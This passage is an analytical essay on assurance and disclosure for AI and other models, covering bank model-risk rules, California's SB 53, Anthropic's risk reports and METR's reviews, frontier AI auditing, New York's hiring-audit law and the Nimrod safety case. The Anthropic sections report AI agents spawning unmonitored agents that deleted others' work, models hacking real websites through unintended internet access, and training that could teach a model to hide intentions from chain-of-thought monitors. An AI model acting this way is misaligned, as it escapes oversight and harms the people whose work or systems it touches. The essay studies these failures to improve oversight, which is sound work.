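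The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and AI agents because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's note, confirms that it still applies to other AI models. The bank would have guidance for its scoring model, which it understands fairly well, but none for the language model that reads incomes from payslips. Any error in those incomes goes straight into the score, so it would make little sense for the bank to manage only the scoring model. When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

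A simple formula may fall outside the American definition of a model, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a manager had guessed the 0.5 in Y = 200 + 0.5X, the formula could fall outside the guidance even if the bank used it to decide every loan. The Prudential Regulation Authority partly addresses this in the UK statement by asking firms to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules that matter to business decisions, and it expects documented controls for simpler ones. It applies its principles to all models, whatever the technology and whether the bank or a supplier built them.

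The UK statement is also unusually specific about what a board should see. Directors should decide how much model risk the bank will accept, including limits on errors and on exceptions to the rules. They should then get regular reports on significant risks from individual models and from all models combined, significant changes in performance, how well the controls work, and how far staff comply with them. For the most important models, directors should challenge the results and know the conditions under which each model should work, what would happen if it performed badly, and how the bank would respond. A director could reasonably ask whether the bank's scoring model still works when unemployment is twice as high as in the training data.

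Internal auditors should check for themselves that the controls are adequate and that the people who validate models have the skill and standing to object. The audit committee should get a report at least once a year on models used for financial reporting, in time for the external auditor to use it. The bank should assess itself against the principles every year and give the findings to its board. It doesn't have to send them to the regulator routinely, but must be able to produce them on request. The bank should also confirm that someone has validated any supplier's model to the bank's own standards, which will be difficult if the supplier won't say how it tested the payslip reader.

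These are expectations, not binding rules, so the contrast with the US is one of degree. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), as amended in April 2026, makes clear that firms do not have to meet the expectations to get permission to use their own capital models. They have more force than the American ones mainly because the regulator can ask for the self-assessment and a named senior manager has to answer for its contents.

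Firms seem comfortable with this. At discussions the Bank of England (2026) held with regulated firms, several participants called the statement pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. This is weak evidence that the principles are strict enough, because firms might be expected to prefer broad principles. It does suggest that a regulator can ask for detailed reports to the board without making firms give up on AI.

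### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. One H100 chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7,900 years to do that many, so the law covers only the very largest training runs. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, meaning incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

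A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors, and makes sure staff follow the framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer chooses most of the framework's content, but failing to follow it is a violation, as is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

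The law specifies who gets which information more explicitly than the bank rules do. The public gets the framework and the release reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must also give employees an anonymous way to report safety concerns internally, and share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors of a Delaware company will then find it hard to argue that they had no reporting system or were never warned.

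SB 53 also provides a workable check on firms' decisions about what to keep secret. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, and an investigator may later be able to compare the two versions.

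The bank would learn only a little from this. If its supplier built the payslip reader on one of these models, the bank could learn the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them from the developer's release report. It would learn nothing about errors on weekly pay, because SB 53 was not designed for that. The bank's scoring model is far too small for the law to cover.

SB 53 also does not require anyone outside the company to check what it publishes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but the developer can lawfully report that it used none. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that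 cared only about the fine might risk it, but one that published a false account of its risks would also have to explain itself to customers, investors and staff.

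## Risk reports by frontier AI companies and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set itself stricter rules than SB 53 imposes. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report describing the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The first two appeared in February and August 2026. An outside reviewer found that one section of the first report did not support its conclusion. In the second report, Anthropic corrected a rating from the first.

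### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets the rules for the company's risk reports. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public, as well as models that only its staff use if the company judges that they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The report must be complete up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

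The February report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered four threats. The first was that a model might sabotage an organisation that uses it, for example by altering the results of safety research. The second was that models might automate research so fully that new technology upsets the balance of power between countries. The third and fourth were that models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, with known types assessed separately from new ones. Anthropic rated the risk from new types as low and the other three risks as very low.

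For each threat, Anthropic has to give its evidence about the models, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. It then explains why it believes the benefits justify the overall risk. Each report must also cover notable cases in which the company's practice departed from what the previous report described, goals it missed, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. Model cards and system cards have no real equivalent to this review of past conduct.

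Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about the models. They do not have to send the report to the board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the directors, until they have made these decisions. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when it relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

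| Reader | What they get |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The complete report |
| All other staff with regular clearance | A version with as few redactions as possible |
| The board and the Trust | The report, the decisions based on it, and colleagues' criticisms |
| An outside reviewer, if there is one | Everything except what the law or a legal duty of confidence prevents Anthropic from sharing |
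| The public | A version that marks each redaction |

Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. The number of readers matters because employees who have seen both the complete and public versions are well placed to notice if the public one is misleading. However, all 200 readers work for Anthropic. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these complaints must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

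Under the policy, Anthropic may redact information to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous details from the public or protect someone's privacy, among other reasons. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. SB 53 has a similar rule on redactions.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has committed to an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this point, so the commitment did not apply to either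 of the first two reports, regardless of how much the company redacted.

The Trust can fill this gap by requesting a public or private review of a whole report or one section. It gained this power on 29 April, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, in an update that also gave it the right to approve the choice of reviewers. It had not requested a review by the time of the August report.

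For a full review, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. The reviewer must judge whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It must also say whether any redacted material affects its disagreements with Anthropic. It must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what it likes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

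The timing of the review is weaker, because the chief executive has already approved the report by the time the reviewer comments. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to work towards having reviews finished before the board sees the report.

The policy also provides for an outside check about once a year on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so an assessor could confirm that the experts drafted a report, colleagues criticised it and the right people signed it, without asking whether its conclusions were correct.

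### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The other leading American developers tie most of their disclosures to particular models. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope and results of its tests with each major launch, along with its reasons for releasing the model. For more dangerous models, it also committed to publishing information about safeguards. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, and in November 2025 it added a separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against its Frontier Safety Framework.

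These documents contain much of the same evidence about what a model can do. But a document about one release has no natural place for a fault that affects several models for a year in a system customers never use. OpenAI has dealt with some such problems by publishing accounts of incidents, and Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Such accounts can be very informative about what went wrong, but they do not commit the company to reporting regularly how much risk it thinks it is imposing on everyone else.

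### METR's review of the February report

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of one section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument took up five of the report's roughly 100 pages, while the argument about sabotage took up 45.

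METR had worked with Anthropic on such reviews before. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In early 2026, METR received an unredacted copy of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. For the May review, Anthropic again shared nonpublic material, and METR also drew on what it had learned in an earlier review.

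This time METR was much more critical. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR also knew from its own research how badly people can judge how AI tools affect their work. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

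METR also found a counting error. One person had not answered a question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

Suppose, for example, that a company asks 16 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and reports that all 16 said no. By the method used for the bank's 59 sign-offs, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 17% of its researchers would say yes. If only 15 people answered, that limit rises to 18%. If the sixteenth would have said yes, it rises to 26%. Missing answers therefore cause little error if people skip questions at random, but more if they skip the ones they find awkward. These figures describe researchers' beliefs about the model, which may be wrong even if the researchers agree.

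METR's other main objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research before reaching that stage, which could contribute to the same danger. A better survey would not have fixed this, because the claim it supported did not cover the whole risk. The bank's fairness test had the same fault when it used evidence about past borrowers to support a claim about applicants.

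METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations since the model's release and on the lack of any public report in that time that the model had automated research in an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

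Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote a second version of the review that took the expected changes into account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It also noted that this conclusion did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic was already using. The review had appeared about three months after the report, and by then the report no longer covered the company's best model.

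### Being right without enough evidence

METR's verdict was reasonable even though Anthropic had reached the right answer, because readers of the February report had to rely on it before the later evidence existed. Assurance is justified confidence, so an assessor has to judge how well the evidence supports a claim as well as whether the claim is true. Accountants apply the same principle when they decline to give an opinion on a control whose records are missing, even though it may have worked.

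Suppose the supplier of the bank's payslip reader claims an error rate below one in 1,000 after testing it on 50 payslips without a mistake. Those results show only that the rate is probably below 6%. If a test on 3,000 payslips later confirms the claim, the supplier was right, but the bank had no good reason to believe the claim when it signed the contract. If the supplier tests its next product on only 50 payslips, a reader with a 2% error rate will still pass more than a third of the time.

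The same applies to the staff survey. While models are far from being able to automate research, almost any assessment method will give the correct answer. The method matters once a model gets close, because a small survey with coarse answers might still produce the same reassuring result. METR was persuaded by months without bad news, and that evidence will not always be available either. A company deciding whether to release a model does not have it yet, because it comes only from people using the model.

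Anthropic's approach has some merit. The company published its evidence, gave METR additional material, and accepted a review in which METR judged its argument inadequate. METR could criticise the survey only because Anthropic had published more than the words "very low". The review also shows that a reviewer that depends on a company for access will sometimes publish an unfavourable verdict.

### What Anthropic corrected in August

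The August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, contains a more serious correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article based on the report, says that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were missing from conversations with outside contractors who help to train and test the models. The gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The same fault kept the conversations out of the logs that Anthropic's reviewers would normally have checked.

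Anthropic went back to the original transcripts and had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which Anthropic's own teams had produced 757. Another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public.

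This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a harmful conversation. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would not establish this. If staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, they could conclude only that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful, which could still mean just under 133,000 harmful exchanges out of 133 million. A better check would be how many known harmful conversations the model catches. The testers' exercises could supply some of these, although people with bad intentions might word their messages more carefully than the testers.

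Anthropic had published the February report while the gap was open and had not considered the contractors' platforms in it as a source of risk. In August it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The change presumably concerns weapons of known types, because Anthropic had already rated the risk from new types as low. It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

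That admission is probably more important than the new rating. Even if everything Anthropic wrote in February about how well its filters worked was accurate, the rating was too favourable because the filters did not cover everyone. An auditor at the bank has the same problem with model changes that nobody logged. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed a list of every way people could access the models, compiled by someone who had not written the report, and a count of the conversations the filters had checked on each. METR had no reason to look for the gap because it had reviewed a different section.

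### Ratings without fixed meanings

Anthropic made a separate change from very low to low in the same report, raising its current rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developers did not intend (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

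In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the 186-page document, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the increase and was inclined to raise the rating further, to "medium". Mowshowitz also pointed out that the ratings do not seem to have strict definitions. Without such definitions, which an auditor would call suitable criteria, an outsider can argue that "low" is too optimistic but cannot show that it is wrong.

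Anthropic has also revised the criteria it does have. Its threshold for new types of biological or chemical weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people who might make them. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help people who might make such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. It revised the threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the August report's cutoff date.

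Anthropic said it made the May change to track the danger more closely, and a company that is learning about a new risk should be able to improve its definitions. Mowshowitz thought the new wording for automated research was fine but worried that the new wording for weapons left out other ways a model could be dangerous. Mowshowitz also thought companies should normally honour a threshold they set in advance, even if they now think it mistaken, because they will be tempted to find reasons to change it just before a release. An outside reviewer could help by judging each model against both the old and the new wording.

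### Controls that failed without anyone noticing

Mowshowitz discusses several other failures that Anthropic disclosed. One concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide such intentions if training rewards or penalises it for what it writes there. Anthropic had tried to exclude the text from its reward calculations, but found that some had leaked in, affecting between 0.2% and 5.1% of training episodes in recent models. It had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then discovered more.

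In another case, Anthropic had set up filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models. Staff discovered this while investigating something else. In a third case, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran without monitoring, and staff found out after the agents had deleted other people's work, apparently by accident.

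In the first two cases, Anthropic had designed a sensible control that did not work as intended. Auditors who test controls want evidence from a whole year of use because of failures like these. The cases also weaken Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably detect a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz objected that the company had failed to notice that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that they had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

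Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic still improved moderately, on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version cannot check that assumption. Most of these failures would have stayed secret if Anthropic had not chosen to publish them, so readers who mark the company down for each one would think better of a competitor that had the same faults but published no risk report.

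Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft risk report left out or distorted anything. The model produced a review in 24 minutes, which began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. The review called the draft candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the model considered among the most informative about how its models behave, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed account instead. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

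Mythos 5's review of the draft report was useful because the model could check the draft against far more of Anthropic's records than outsiders normally see. It can't count as independent assurance, since Anthropic had trained the model and the report was partly about whether models like it can be trusted.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in leading AI companies. Companies have good reasons to keep some of the relevant details confidential, and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. They therefore want independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. Their scale of four AI Assurance Levels is meant to show how much a given audit can establish.

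| Level | What the auditors do | How far they rely on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information | A great deal |
| 2 | Get more non-public information and look at practices across the company | Less |
| 3 | Get much deeper access over a longer period | Little |
| 4 | Verify the company's activities continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | So little that governments could use the result to enforce a treaty |

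They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general. The second level is the highest they consider feasible so far, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's review of the February report fits the first level at most, since it covered one section and relied largely on material that Anthropic supplied. The review could show that the evidence in that section was too weak, but not that the rest of the report was complete. A second-level audit would have been more likely to find the gap with the contractors, because the auditors could have asked different teams how people access the models and compared the answers.

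Anthropic's two reports largely support the argument that publication is not enough, but publication did allow Mowshowitz, who had no special access, to find places where Anthropic's conclusions did not follow from its premises. Anyone with enough time and knowledge can check an argument that a company has published in full, but checking whether the company's factual statements are true, and whether it has left anything out, requires access to the company.

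### Reviews that depend on the company's consent

At present the companies decide who gets this access. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and no law requires it to have any. Members of Congress met the limits of this arrangement when they asked Anthropic about the three hacking incidents. In a follow-up letter, published by the office of Representative Greg Casar (2026), they called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". They wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had promised to work with METR on an independent review, and the members asked whether and when it would publish METR's findings in full. The letter gives only their side of the exchange. They could do little more than ask again, because a letter cannot compel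 an answer.

Reviewers also depend on the company's employees, who can explain the records and point out what is missing. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

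The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a reviewer it has invited in. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. In either case, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell reviewers, and reviewers will find it hard to know what was held back. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which employees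 may talk to the reviewer and what they may share. They could also let the reviewer help settle disputes about whether someone broke the agreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed taking some of these decisions away from the companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

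Evaluators who worked inside a company could address several of the problems in Anthropic's reports. They would not have to wait three months to comment on a model the company had already surpassed. They could see which controls were running day to day and ask about systems nobody had thought to put in a report. A legal right to be there would also make them less worried about losing access if they published bad news.

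Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could benefit from a law that required its competitors to undergo checks it already partly accepts. That is a reason to examine details such as which companies the law would cover and who would appoint the evaluators, but it does not show that the checks would fail.

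Experience with banks suggests a different concern, that regulators may not act on problems even when they have examiners on site. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. The OCC had examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC concluded that it had not acted in time or effectively, although it had known about complaints for years. Evaluators inside an AI company would therefore need someone outside the company with a duty to act on their findings by a deadline.

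## How disclosure goes wrong: selective reporting, box-ticking and misplaced trust

Since July 2023, a New York City agency has been able to fine employers that use certain hiring software without publishing a yearly bias audit. Most employers have published nothing, and the agency has rarely been able to tell whether they were required to. Even when firms do publish, their documents can satisfy an assessor while nobody examines the real danger, and readers may come to trust a system because it has documents, regardless of what they contain.

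### Hiring audits in New York City

The city's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or scores them above the median. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

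40% / 50% = 0.8

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in the autumn after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through websites and job advertisements, as an applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time.

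These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. If no report can be found on an employer's website, the employer may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where nobody would find it. It may also have decided that its software is outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, but an outsider cannot see how much weight each gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

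The researchers named this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not those that hadn't.

Surprisingly few of the impact ratios that employers published, nine of 386, were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and the city must first discover it. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more. The pattern is what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results, though the researchers could not prove that they had.

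Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap is suggestive at best.

The published audits also had gaps, because many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose that in the example above, another 30 men and 30 women applied without stating their sex, and 18 of the men and six of the women advanced. The true figures would then be 68 of 130 men and 46 of 130 women. The impact ratio would be 0.68, so the published 0.8 would have hidden a clear breach of the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this much difference.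 They also found that employers and auditors tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results, so people could check whether a tool was getting fairer only if they had saved a copy.

### When silence should count against a firm

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that firms should find it hard to hide bad news. Suppose five employers have audits with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and applicants prefer fairer employers. If nobody publishes, applicants can only assume that each employer has the average ratio, 0.79. The three employers above that average gain by publishing. Applicants then know that the two silent employers average 0.65, so the one with 0.70 publishes too. Only the employer with 0.60 stays silent, and applicants can infer that it has the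 lowest ratio.

The argument holds only if applicants know that the employer has a result to publish, publishing is cheap, results are hard to fake, and applicants notice who is silent and care about it. In New York, the first condition failed badly, and some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that of 1,000 employers, 700 use no software the law covers, 200 use fair software and 100 use unfair software. 180 of the employers with fair software publish their audits, and none of those with unfair software do. Of the 820 silent employers, 100 (12%) use unfair software. That is barely more than the 10% among all employers, so an applicant learns almost nothing from silence. If applicants knew which 300 employers used covered software, only 120 of those would be silent, and 83% of the silent ones would have unfair software.

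The other conditions were weak too. Employers took a legal risk by publishing a bad result, and even a good one could help someone suing them. Few applicants would have noticed a missing report, since even trained students often could not find reports that did exist.

People also tend to infer too little from missing information, even when the rules are simple. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player received a number that another player had to guess. The first player could reveal the number or say nothing, but could not lie, and did better if the guess was high. These players mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many guessers still guessed too high when the number was withheld. They improved with repeated feedback on their guesses, which job applicants almost never get.

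The best response is therefore to change the rules so that when an employer discloses nothing, the reason is clear. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and that employers publish their audits in one place and in one format. A city could go further and require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such system. An employer that filed neither would plainly be in breach, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a failure to post an audit.

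Lawmakers could also reduce the risks of being honest. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 lets courts consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That gives employers a reason to test, but the law doesn't require them to test or to publish the results.

### An agency that waited for complaints

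New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told city councillors that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the law by the previous mayor's administration, and had received few complaints. The commissioner said the agency would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

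In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work during the law's first two years. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had taken the low number of complaints as a sign that little was wrong, but like the students, it couldn't tell what the silence meant. Applicants usually can't tell that software has ranked them, and those who suspected it might not have got through.

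The agency had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, including possible problems with the auditors' independence and the data they had used. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency chose the 32 from lists of employers already known to have published audits. It therefore examined only firms that had made some effort to comply, and could learn nothing from them about other employers.

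The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, though these two changes were probably the most likely to reveal what employers had left out.

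The agency may be changing its approach. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division. It also lists automated decisions among the agency's priorities. However, the firm has an interest in making clients take the risk of enforcement seriously, and more staff will help only if they look at employers that have published nothing.

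### When checking replaces the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and local councils. Auditors could rarely judge medical care or teaching directly, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling quality, a practice Power called the "control of control". A hospital could pass if it had a procedure for reviewing its surgeons, kept minutes and followed up on action points, even though the auditor did not know whether the surgery was any good.

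Power described two ways this goes wrong. One is decoupling, in which the organisation sets up a unit to satisfy the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. At the bank, a documentation team might fill in template model cards that the developers never read, which wastes money. The other is colonisation, in which people change their work to suit the audit. This can make the system worse. A developer with two days left before launch might rerun the tests on the official checklist because that fills in more boxes, even though feeding the payslip reader strange documents might find more faults.

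Power's book is mainly an interpretation of how institutions behave, and it does not measure how often audits do more harm than good. Taken as a case against checking, its argument would also rule out checks that are useful. New York's hiring law produced an extreme example of the control of control that Power describes, in which the Comptroller's staff audited the agency's review of published summaries of audits. Yet the staff found at least 16 possible violations that the agency had missed, because they went back to the summaries and read them carefully. Power's critique does establish that the existence of an audit is poor evidence until one knows how directly the auditor examined its subject.

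### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression that the crew could not reach. Decades earlier, the designers had put the pipe too close to the fuel system, and later modifications, including the addition of air-to-air refuelling, had increased the danger.

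The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was meant to find dangers like this one. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

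The inquiry found that most people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The hazard that probably killed the crew was listed, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "open" and "unclassified". The company had left about 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports. The Ministry's project team then did not examine the remaining hazards carefully enough.

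The process therefore had all the parts of good assurance, at least on paper: a structured argument, a log of hazards, an independent adviser and a customer who signed at the end. A director who checked only whether these existed would have found all four. It would have been better to ask how many hazards remained open, which ones could destroy the aircraft, and who had looked at the pipe.

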